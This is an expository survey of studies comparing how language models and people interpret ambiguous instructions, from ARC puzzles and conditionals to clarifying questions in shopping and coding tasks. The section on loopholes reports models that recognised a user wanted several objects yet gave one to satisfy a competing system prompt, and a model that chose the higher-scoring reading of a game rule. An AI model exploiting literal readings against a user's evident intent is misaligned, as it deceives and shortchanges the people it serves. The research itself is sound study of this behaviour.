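An unintended rule often gives the right answer on one grid, so a better test uses several grids for each rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of this kind and used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test items each. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

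The best of the eight reasoning models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the individual items. It solved at least one item in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. These figures show how much a single correct answer is worth. Suppose an experimenter picks a puzzle and one of its items at random, and the model solves it. The probability that it solves all ten items is

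23.17% ÷ 63.48% ≈ 36.5%.

So nearly two times out of three, a correct answer came from a puzzle on which the model failed at least one other item.

Some of those failures were surely slips rather than signs of a different rule. A solver who always has the right rule but copies one grid in ten incorrectly would get all ten items right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Mondorf and colleagues did not classify stated rules, so their results can't separate misreadings from slips. At least one model solved all ten items for 68.88% of the puzzles, so most of the puzzles were solvable. They tested only models that anyone can download, and no people, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models or humans would do.

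More test items make a wrong rule easier to detect, and more examples make a solver less likely to adopt one. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model, VARC, from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten items in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, far more than Qwen3.5-27B did with three. Additional examples would help a small model for many reasons, but this result is what we would expect if three examples often left it with a partial rule or a shortcut.

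*PotARCin* includes a similar check on GPT-5.4. The experimenters chose 20 puzzles on which the model had passed all five additional tests, leaving out those with the simplest rules. They then gave it ten more sets of tests for each puzzle, and it failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Passing five different tests once each therefore didn't show that the model could use the rule reliably.

### The rules behind people's mistakes

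People also arrive at unintended rules, and often at the same ones. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, 40 of them supervised over video and 220 online. Participants drew their answers freely and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. The supervised group solved about 90% of the puzzles, and the online group solved about 80%.

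Participants could colour every cell however they liked, so random mistakes would almost never have matched. But on many puzzles, five or more people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt. In a puzzle that required completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer and 71 gave one of three common wrong answers, though each of those three may have been less common than the correct one.

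Ahn and colleagues recorded each change people made to the grid, which helps show how they reached these answers. In a puzzle about recolouring small groups of cells, people who made the common mistakes worked almost as directly as those who were right. They seem to have settled on a rule and carried it out rather than guessing or giving up. The experimenters attribute this to shared inductive biases.

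It is less clear whether the common mistakes count as unintended rules in the sense used for ConceptARC. The experimenters suggest that the examples supported an alternative generalisation, but note that people's assumptions were not always strictly consistent with the examples. They didn't ask participants to state their rules. Some shared errors may therefore be valid alternative readings, and others may come from overlooking the same detail.

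These cases are missing from the human data on ConceptARC, which included rules only for correct answers. A model that gave one of the common wrong answers to the rotating pattern would score zero on that puzzle, even though many people gave the same answer.

Some evidence suggests that models find people's mistakes plausible. *PotARCin* includes 50 new puzzles with wrong answers made by people. Asked whether these answers followed the rule, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of them, a higher rate than for any kind of computer-generated wrong answer. But only some of the answers were real mistakes by people who had tried the puzzles; the puzzles' creators made the others wrong on purpose. Accepting a wrong answer is also easier than coming up with it. A more direct test would be to give models the puzzles that Ahn and colleagues used and count how often they produce the same wrong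 grids as people.

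## What an instruction leaves unsaid

The prompts in the experiments so far were ambiguous mainly because their examples fit several rules. Ordinary instructions often come without examples, and they are ambiguous because the writer has left something out. Someone told to "stack two blocks to the left of the tower" has to choose the blocks' colour because the instruction doesn't specify it. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models fill such gaps, using instructions from an earlier experiment with people.

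### The colour of the next block

In the earlier experiment, which Naszádi and colleagues also published in 2026, participants followed written instructions to build small structures from coloured blocks. A typical instruction was to stack three blue blocks and then stack two blocks beside them, with no colour given for the second stack. Others gave the colour but not the number. Without any practice, participants assumed that any missing detail should match the structure they had just built, so they made the second stack blue too.

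The instructions came from two invented speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. After each attempt, the builder learned which structure the speaker had intended. Pia's structures always matched the default reading, but Lisa's matched it in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Because the details Lisa did state were always reliable, a good builder would keep trusting them while becoming less sure about what she left out.

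Bila and colleagues turned this into text for three models, which replied with the colour and coordinates of each block and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each model completed 30 sessions with both speakers. The table covers only the incomplete instructions, and its confidence ratings are estimates from the experimenters' regression.

| Model | Followed the default with Pia | Followed the default with Lisa | Confidence with Pia | Confidence with Lisa |
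|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |

All three models made the same default assumption as people, although nothing in the prompt told them to. Once Lisa's feedback began to contradict it, GPT-5.1 and Gemini guessed other colours and heights more often, while Claude hardly changed. People also vary. Some keep to the default and report less confidence, while others start guessing.

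Guessing a height other than the default probably doesn't help. Stacks on the grid can be two to five blocks high, and Lisa's structures match the default a third of the time. If the rest are spread evenly over the other three heights, each of those heights is right only 22% of the time. The default is then still the best single guess, and Claude was right to keep making it. Claude's confidence is harder to defend, because it fell by only 0.1 points even though the default was wrong for Lisa two thirds of the time. GPT-5.1's confidence fell by 0.6 points, and people's fell the most.

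Confidence stayed high on complete instructions from both speakers, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini had become less confident only about the gaps in Lisa's instructions. But when asked to compare the speakers, all three models wrongly said that Lisa left out more information. Their lower confidence also didn't lead to better choices. When the models could give up a few points to ask a question, GPT-5.1 almost never did, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa.

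These models may also be more sensitive to missing information than most. The experimenters chose them partly because, in a pilot, their confidence had dropped when instructions were incomplete. They left out Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1, which built the structures about as accurately but reported full confidence throughout.

### "If" and "only if"

Conditional sentences leave something out too. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" leaves unstated what happens if you don't mow it, but most people understand that they won't get the money. In classical logic, the sentence rules out only the case where you mow the lawn and don't get the $50. The "only if" reading, which linguists call conditional perfection, also rules out getting the $50 without mowing.

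| Outcome | Allowed by the logical reading | Allowed by the "only if" reading |
|---|---|---|
| You mow the lawn and get $50 | Yes | Yes |
| You mow the lawn and get nothing | No | No |
| You don't mow the lawn and get $50 | Yes | No |
| You don't mow the lawn and get nothing | Yes | Yes |

Someone who writes "if an email mentions a refund, forward it to accounts" hasn't said what to do with other emails, but would be annoyed if accounts received them all. AmbiBench's instructions avoid this problem by telling the reader to output X if the sentence has some feature "and Y otherwise".

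*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and nobody has mowed it. Participants were asked whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50. The experimenters counted "no" as reading "if" to mean "only if". People gave that answer more than 88% of the time on average, with little difference between languages.

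The models mostly fell into two groups.

| Usual pattern | Models |
|---|---|
| "Only if" | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o-mini, OLMo 2 32B, Mistral 7B, Nemotron Nano 9B |
| Logical reading | GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-oss 120b, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Qwen3-VL 235B, GLM-4.6, Sonar Reasoning Pro, Virtuoso Large |
| Mixed or neither | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4 reasoning plus, Falcon 7B, DistilBERT |

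Each model answered 36 items like the one about the lawn. Llama 3.3 gave the "only if" answer on 35 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4. Only eight of the 25 models usually shared the main human reading, and most of the strongest commercial models in the study were not among them.

Llama 3.3 scored near-perfectly, but its answers differed from people's on another kind of conditional in the experiment, such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". Linguists call these biscuit conditionals, after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin. The pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, so the expected answer is "yes" even when he isn't. People answered "yes" 57% of the time, while Llama 3.3 did so on 6 of 36 items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models like Llama 3.3 apply "if and only if" to every conditional, regardless of its content.

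The wording of the question allows another explanation. Someone could answer "no" to "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" because they think Paul wasn't paid, or because they think Mary's words give no reason to believe he was. A reader with the second reason would answer "no" about both the lawn and the pizza, as Llama 3.3 did. The human figure of 88% may include some of these readers.

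The scoring also counts the logically correct answer as a mistake. If Paul didn't mow the lawn, logic alone can't settle whether he got €50. A model that says it can't tell is scored as missing the human reading, although its answer may reflect caution about a question that looks like a logic puzzle. The experiment asked models to judge a statement rather than carry out an instruction, so a model that gives this answer about Paul might still forward only the refund emails.

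### A clear task with an unclear sentence

Linguists have measured people's default readings of ambiguous sentences for decades, so these sentences are a useful comparison. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, used sentences such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard" and asked who had the beard. In such tests the input is ambiguous but the task is clear, because the reader knows what the question is asking.

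English speakers and the three models all usually choose the man, the nearer noun, but the models do so somewhat more often. The 65 participants chose the son, the earlier noun, in 26.8% of their answers, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.7% for Llama 3.1 70B and 19.7% for GPT-4o.

Earlier research found that Chinese speakers also prefer the equivalent of choosing the man, which Lee and colleagues call low attachment. It found that speakers of Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish prefer high attachment, the equivalent of choosing the son. The table averages the models' rates of high attachment over three orders of the answer options.

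| Language | Usual human preference | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Low | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Chinese | Low | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| Japanese | High | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Korean | High | 14% | 28% | 41% |
| Spanish | High | 25% | 40% | 56% |
| Russian | High | 31% | 48% | 58% |

Most of these rates are below 50%, so the models usually kept the English-like preference in languages where people do not. Only Llama 3.1 exceeded 50%, in Spanish and Russian. The language still affected the models' choices. GPT-4o chose high attachment more than twice as often in Russian as in English, which is closer to the human preference but still less than half the time.

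The order of the answer options also mattered more than Lee and colleagues suggest. Llama 3.1's rate in Korean was 23% with one order and 55% with the other, so reversing the order changed its default. Claude's rate in Japanese ranged from 9% to 38%. The experimenters tested people only in English, so the human preferences for the other five languages come from different sentences and methods.

In another set of English sentences, common knowledge made one noun the more likely match for the description. In "the son of the woman who had a beard", for example, most people should choose the son as the one with the beard. Human participants followed common knowledge in 64% of cases, compared with 73% for Claude, 74% for GPT-4o and 58% for Llama 3.1. Lee and colleagues interpret the human result as flexibility, since women can have beards. It could equally show that people sometimes read quickly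 and choose the nearer noun. The higher scores of Claude and GPT-4o are weak evidence that models are rigid, especially as Llama 3.1 scored lower than people.

### Noticing that a sentence is unclear

A model can choose the same reading of a sentence as most people without noticing that the sentence allows another. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities with pronouns. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most people take "he" to be Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving.

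The human answers came from a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues, whose participants could choose "definitely" or "probably" for either person, or "mostly ambiguous". Shore and colleagues calculated that people resolved 77% of the clear sentences correctly and detected the ambiguity in 78% of the ambiguous ones. The models did well on either the clear sentences or the ambiguous ones, depending on the prompt.

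| Reader and prompt | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguous sentences detected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to consider whether there is enough context to answer confidently | 37.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context can resolve the ambiguity | 5.2% | 99.6% |
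| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| o3, told to answer "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous | 41.6% | 73.2% |

A reader who called sentences ambiguous at random could total at most 100% on the two measures. For example, a reader who called 80% of sentences ambiguous would detect 80% of the ambiguous ones but resolve at most 20% of the clear ones. GPT-4o's best total is about 127%, so it could tell the two kinds of sentence apart to some extent. Llama 3.1's total with the simple instruction is only 92%. When asked whether the context could resolve "the ambiguity", which presupposes that there is one, GPT-4o called nearly everything ambiguous.

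People's total is 155%, but the scoring favours them. A "probably" answer counts as correct for a clear sentence if it names the right person, and it counts as detecting the ambiguity in an unclear one. Someone who always answered "probably" and picked the likelier person would therefore get full marks on both. In the prompts that mentioned ambiguity, the models had to give a name or say "Ambiguous", with no middle option. If only "definitely" counts as resolving a clear sentence, the human score on clear sentences drops from 77% to 51% and the total drops to about 129%, which is only slightly better than GPT-4o's.

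Each model does show the trade-off, but the gap between GPT-4o and people could therefore be much smaller than it seems. A fairer test would give people the same choice between a name and "Ambiguous". Even when GPT-4o had the same five options as people, its accuracy differed more by gender. It gave the strictly correct answer for 52% of clear sentences about men but only 35% of those about women, compared with 53% and 49% for people.

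### Whether a word covers a case

Even when an instruction names a category, it may not settle which cases belong there. Everyone agrees that a horse is an animal, but people disagree about whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping". An American court faced that question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, and Judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models about the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that models trained on so much text could predict how ordinary people use words.

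Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, an accident damages a satellite navigation device in a car, and the policy covers car "accessories". More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policies covered these claims, with about 30 answers per story. The experimenters compared each model's probabilities with the share of people who thought the policy covered the claim, and treated no answer as legally correct.

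GPT-4 was the best match, with an R² of 0.60, followed by the instruction-tuned version of Llama 70B, with 0.52. None of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27. These are also favourable estimates, because each model was scored on whichever of nine question formats suited it best. GPT-4's probabilities correctly predicted the majority's verdict for 83% of the stories, even with a cut-off chosen from the human data. Always predicting "covered" would have been right for 61%.

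Some disagreements between GPT-4 and people were large. In one story, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage. The question directed attention to "internal source", which a bathtub arguably is, while people may have been more struck that paint isn't water.

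The format of the question often mattered more than the story. The nine versions of the question included "is John covered", "is John not covered", "do you agree that John is covered" and a choice between two lettered options. The untuned version of Llama 70B judged 83% of the claims covered when the lettered options were in one order and 4% when they were in the other. Across 15 models and 138 stories, all nine versions produced the same verdict in only 9 of 2,070 cases, while coin tosses would produce about 8.

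That comparison is unfair to GPT-4. At least eight of its nine verdicts agreed for 68 of the 138 stories, while coin tosses would agree that often for only about five stories. The format that changed its answers most was "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered", which Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge is hard for humans too. Nobody gave people all nine formats, so the study can't show how much steadier their answers would have been than GPT-4's.

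The models were also old or lightly trained by 2026 standards. The experimenters chose them because Newsom's argument was about the value of reading enormous amounts of text. The results count against that argument, but they don't show how well a current model with much more post-training would predict people's judgments.

### Seeing the intended reading and choosing another

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found cases in which a model departed from the intended reading for some reason other than having missed it.

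In their main experiment, a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) told the model to keep as many of its objects as possible but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. Giving one ring satisfies a very literal reading of "some" and lets the model keep the rest. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini-2.0-Flash also tended to give one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more.

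In a separate prompt, Choi and colleagues asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash answered "more than one" every time. Both models could therefore identify the likely intention, but they still gave one object when the system prompt rewarded it. In one explanation, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and usually meant a small, unspecified quantity, then chose the smallest quantity that would count. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the answers to the separate prompt don't depend on that explanation.

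A test that only counted the rings would have scored this as a misunderstanding. A misunderstanding calls for a clearer request or a model that is better at inferring intentions, but Llama could already infer the intention. The problem was how it weighed the user's request against a competing instruction. Arguably, it weighed them correctly, since whoever wrote the system prompt wanted it to keep as many rings as possible, and one ring was the only answer that satisfied both instructions to the letter.

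The evidence from a card game is weaker. A rule awarded 10 points for a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped card with a black background and an H earns 10 points if the H alone is enough to meet the description, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. The experimenters swapped the payouts to see whether a model would change its reading to get the higher score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, but far from always. In one answer it listed both readings and chose the one worth 90 points.

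Models knew that the opponent would want them to score fewer points, but the opponent's preference doesn't show which reading the rule's author intended. The rule is ambiguous, so choosing the higher-scoring reading is different from giving one ring to someone who clearly wanted several. A similar test with tax laws has a further problem, because many of the models, including Claude, usually predicted that the government would prefer to collect less tax. For these models, choosing the lower bill may not have conflicted with anyone's wishes.

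Claude's results also show that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole doesn't reliably predict its behaviour with another. Claude gave users several objects when they asked for "some", but it exploited the card rule more than any other model. The DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained on long step-by-step reasoning, rarely exploited either kind of loophole, except for the smallest, which often picked the lower tax rate without following the rules at all.

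Choi and colleagues gave language models 36 stories from a study of how people use loopholes (Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), but did not test people themselves. In one story, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. Bridgers and colleagues found that people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. The models' responses did not vary consistently with who was asking. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash also gave away a single object whether they had 10 or 10,000, regardless of the price.

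## Asking before acting on an ambiguous request

Someone who gets an ambiguous request can usually ask what it means, but the participants and models in AmbiBench had to answer from the prompt alone. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), an assistant could question a user for up to 15 turns before settling on a task. When the opening request was vague, 14 language models found the intended task 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the kind of task. People in the assistant's role found it 48% of the time, but they were given clearer requests.

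### A hidden task and a choice at each turn

A POMDP, or "partially observable Markov decision process", is a mathematical model of someone who makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. A doctor choosing between another test and starting treatment is in this position, because the illness is hidden and each test gives only partial evidence about it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

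In the experiment, the state at turn t is

sₜ = (x*, iₜ, hₜ),

where x* is the intended task, iₜ is the user's current idea of what they want, and hₜ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only hₜ. At each turn it can ask a question, which brings an answer and may also sharpen the user's idea, or commit to a task, which ends the conversation.

### Turning a product into a vague request

Dai and colleagues start with a fully specified task and hide most of its details. One shopping task is to buy a "Construction Excavator Toy Truck with Electric Universal Wheel for 3+ Years Old". A language model rewrites it as three possible opening requests. The abstract one is "I need something to keep him busy". The moderate one is for a fun toy that will hold his attention, and the concrete one describes a little kid who loves big construction vehicles and finds quiet toys boring.

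In the abstract request, "him" could refer to a toddler, a teenager or a dog, so the assistant might ask what he likes. A language model plays the user and gives short answers based only on the user's current idea. After each exchange, a language model that knows the real product updates that idea, but only with details the conversation has brought up. A question that mentions vehicles could lead the user towards construction toys, while a question about the budget might not change the idea at all.

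After every turn, the assistant also ranks 15 products: the real one and the first 14 Amazon results for the same kind of item. It does this in a separate conversation, so it can't use the list to choose its questions. When the real product was a red devil costume, the others included an inflatable dinosaur, a bumblebee and a child's astronaut suit. An assistant that had learned only that the user wanted an inflatable costume would have to guess among all 15.

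The main score is the share of conversations in which the intended task is ranked first when the assistant commits. Random guessing would score 6.7%. A second score, the reward, gives credit for near misses and charges for each turn:

reward = 1.5 × (1 − (rank − 1)/14) − 0.02 × turns.

Ranking the right product third after five turns, for example, earns about 1.19.

The experiment also covers coding tasks and professional work, such as drafting a letter of intent for a property purchase. For these, a language model wrote the 14 alternatives by changing details of the real task. One coding task was to train an image classifier for 500 steps, and some alternatives asked for 1,000 or 2,000 steps and a different output file. Dai and colleagues told the model to change only details for which several values were equally ordinary. If the real task used the obvious choice for a detail, all 14 alternatives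 kept it.

### How the models failed

The table shows how often the models found the intended task, averaged over all 14.

| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Moderate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Concrete | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The concrete requests for professional and coding tasks included file names and key numbers, so the models could pick the right task. The concrete shopping requests only described what the user would like, so many similar products still fit. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. With abstract requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 61% of the coding tasks and GPT-5.4 found 25%.

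Dai and colleagues describe three failures: acting too early, interacting ineffectively and leaving the ambiguity unresolved. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of acting too early. With abstract requests, it acted after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns in all three settings, although it was instructed to keep asking until it was confident. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns but found only 16% of the products, so more conversation doesn't help much if the questions are poor.

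The experimenters measured unresolved ambiguity as the normalised entropy of a model's probabilities over the 15 candidates. This entropy is 1 when all the candidates are equally probable and 0 when the model is certain. On abstract shopping requests, GPT-5.4's entropy was on average no lower at the end of the conversation than at the start. In 77% of the coding conversations, the smallest model in the GPT-5.4 family committed to a wrong candidate while relatively uncertain.

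The experimenters turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the results may understate what the models could do with more reasoning.

### People in the assistant's role

Fifty people recruited through Prolific each questioned the simulated user about one of five products, then ranked the same kind of 15-item list. They scored 48%. On the same five products and requests, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%, and the median model scored about 25%. These requests were concrete, so the human score isn't directly comparable with the 22% to 32% for abstract requests.

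The lead over the median model is about 23 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 points. The lead over GLM-5.1 is 11 points and could easily be due to chance. The results also vary greatly between products.

| Product | People | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antacid | 67% | 8% | 38% |
| Wellington boots | 50% | 8% | 23% |
| Travel mug | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Dog treats | 67% | 96% | 100% |
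| Toiletry bag | 33% | 23% | 69% |

People did far better than the models on the antacid and the boots, but 13 of the 14 models beat them on the dog treats. The overall gap could have been much larger or smaller with another set of five products.

The average rewards are not a reliable way to compare people with models, because the human figures don't fit the published formula. People averaged 0.64, the lowest score, against 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. Six of the nine people asked about dog treats ranked the right product first, which alone would bring the group's average to 1.0. Using all 15 turns would subtract only 0.3, so the average can't be below 0.70 under the formula, but the paper gives 0.675. The human rewards may be on a different scale.

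Testing how well models interpret answers separately from how well they ask questions shows more clearly where the human advantage comes from. Dai and colleagues gave the models the participants' conversations and asked them to rank the products. The median model's score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the participants. The models could evidently use the answers to good questions but had more trouble getting those answers themselves.

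### Checking the simulated user

The simulated user might behave differently from a real one. To test this, Dai and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three models. Each person played the user, and the model had to find a hidden product from that person's Amazon purchases. The researchers then built a simulated user for each product. On average, the models found the product 40.9% of the time with real users and 42.0% with simulated ones.

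Although the averages are close, the individual models' scores differed more, and in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 scored 50% with real users and 37% with simulated ones, while Qwen3.5-9B scored about 29% and 42% (inferred from the averages). With so few users, these differences could be chance, but a real difference of ten points or more for a particular model is also possible.

The real users also knew exactly what they had bought, so the check covers concrete requests but not the abstract ones that produced the 22% to 32% figures. Its conversations were also long, averaging 10 to 12 turns with GPT-5.4, so it provides little evidence about conversations that end after one or two.

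### Training a model to ask

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate 500 conversations, each the best of five sampled attempts. In reinforcement learning, it held its own conversations and received a higher reward the higher it ranked the right product at the end.

| Result | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
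|---|---|---|---|
| Right product first, abstract requests | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident, abstract requests | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain, abstract requests | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Right product first, the five products that people were tested on | 26.6% | 22.5% | 27.5% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped with abstract requests, and both methods made the model much less likely to be confidently wrong. An assistant that can detect its own uncertainty could at least warn the user.

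But neither method measurably narrowed the gap with people. On the five products in the human study, the untrained model was 21 points behind. Reinforcement learning raised its score by one point and supervised fine-tuning lowered it by four, both well within the margin of error. The requests for those products were concrete, like those used in training. The experimenters trained only one small model, so the results don't show how much a larger one would gain.

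### What the gap measures

A model could share all of people's default readings and still fail this test. Defaults are enough for some ordinary instructions, such as when a builder assumes that a second stack of blocks should match the first, but an assistant could not use them to work out that "something to keep him busy" means an electric toy excavator. In the coding and professional tasks, the experimenters made the candidates differ only where there was no obvious default. The gap therefore mainly reflects how well people and models ask questions. To compare defaults as well, the experimenters could have had people rank the products before asking anything.

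People also failed often, with only 24 of the 50 participants (48%) succeeding. Some of those who failed had enough information, since several models did better with the same conversations. Other products may have been nearly impossible to identify, since only two of 11 people found the travel mug. Without a score for an ideal questioner, it is unclear how much better anyone could have done.

The scoring also penalizes questions very little. Moving the right product up one place adds 1.5/14, or about 0.11, to the score, which equals the penalty for five turns. In everyday life, a question can be more trouble than a mistake. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh the two, but they did not test language models.

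In their first experiment, 125 people chose a bartender's reply to "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could name only the cocktails, name only the soft drinks, list everything, or ask which kind the customer wanted. Suppose that a short list of the right kind is worth 1 and a short list of the wrong kind is worth 0. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind, and let δ be the cost of reciting the full list. Naming the likelier kind loses ε on average compared with knowing what the customer wants, and listing everything loses δ. A bartender who doesn't ask therefore loses at least

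expected regret = min(ε, δ).

If either number is small, there is little reason to ask. Participants' choices broadly fit this. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made them ask more often when there were eight drinks to list, but not when there were four.

A second experiment, with 120 people, used requests such as one to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. The rated likelihood of asking was about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. Participants were also somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

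### When people and models choose to ask

The models' tendency to act too early doesn't appear in every task. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 people with three models in a version of Battleship. On each turn, a player could ask a yes-or-no question about the hidden ships or fire at a square, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game.

People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout asked most of them at the start. About 15% of GPT-4o's questions and 19% of Llama-4-Scout's could not have provided new information. The weaker models therefore asked more questions than people did but got less information from each, much as Qwen3.5-9B did in the shopping conversations. The comparison is only partly relevant to ambiguous requests, because the goal of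 sinking the ships was clear to every player and only the ships' locations were hidden.

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied requests that really were ambiguous. They took 100 recorded conversations from the video game Minecraft, in which one person told another what to build, and gave models the same conversations up to the point where the builder had to respond. One instruction was to put a tower on "the red end" of a structure, which could have meant either end. The human builders asked about none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. The builders did ask when an instruction left out information they needed, such as the colour of the blocks.

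The models had an extra reason to ask, because the experimenters had told them to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. The human builders could also guess with little risk, since a misplaced block is easy to move. They often built something first and then asked "like that?", which the models never did. One builder misunderstood "the previous one", had to redo the work, and then checked the new version this way. In the shopping experiment, neither people nor models could do this, because committing to a product ended the conversation.

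## Base models and feedback-trained models compared

On AmbiBench, the feedback-trained model text-davinci-002 identified the intended task from examples much more reliably than the base model davinci did. But Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting how people respond. These findings may not conflict, because people often answer wrongly, and a model can become less like them as it becomes more accurate. The experiments also used different tasks and models from different years, so the best evidence on whether the findings conflict comes from matched pairs of models given the same tests.

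### Practice on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002 had learned from training prompts that paired unclear instructions with examples. To test whether such training would be enough, they fine-tuned davinci on AmbiBench prompts.

The experimenters trained davinci on four of the six features and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this for each pair. The training set had 272 prompts, 68 for each feature, and each prompt contained 4 to 20 sentences. In a prompt about locations, for example, both the subject and the location varied, so davinci had to use the labels to work out which one mattered. They also trained a control version on prompts in which only one feature varied. For instance, the places might be indoor or outdoor, but every subject was human.

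After the ambiguous training, davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three pairs of unfamiliar features, and it seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The control version did not improve. Both versions had practised with the same format and the same kinds of sentence, so the gain must have come from practice at choosing between two features that varied.

These "ambiguous" prompts were rarely ambiguous by the end. Suppose that davinci learned mainly from the last label in each prompt. In a prompt with k sentences, k − 1 labelled examples come before that label. Both rules still fit those examples with a probability of (1/2)ᵏ⁻², and if they do, they disagree about the last sentence half the time. The average probability that the last label was still uncertain is therefore

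(1/17) × Σ (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ ≈ 1.5%, over k = 4 to 20,

or about four of the 272 prompts. Davinci practised using evidence that settled the task. It had almost no practice with unsettled tasks, and since either feature in a pair was equally likely to be the intended one, the training had no reason to teach it a default reading.

### What the practice does not explain

The experiment shows that practice with such prompts is enough to produce the improvement, at least on AmbiBench. Feedback training may not have improved text-davinci-002 in the same way, since that model also differed from davinci in its pretraining data and possibly its size.

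The explanation also has to account for why feedback training lowered the accuracy of curie, a smaller model. Perhaps a small model can't benefit from this kind of practice, or perhaps OpenAI's training data contained too little of it. Fine-tuning curie on the same 272 prompts would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned only davinci.

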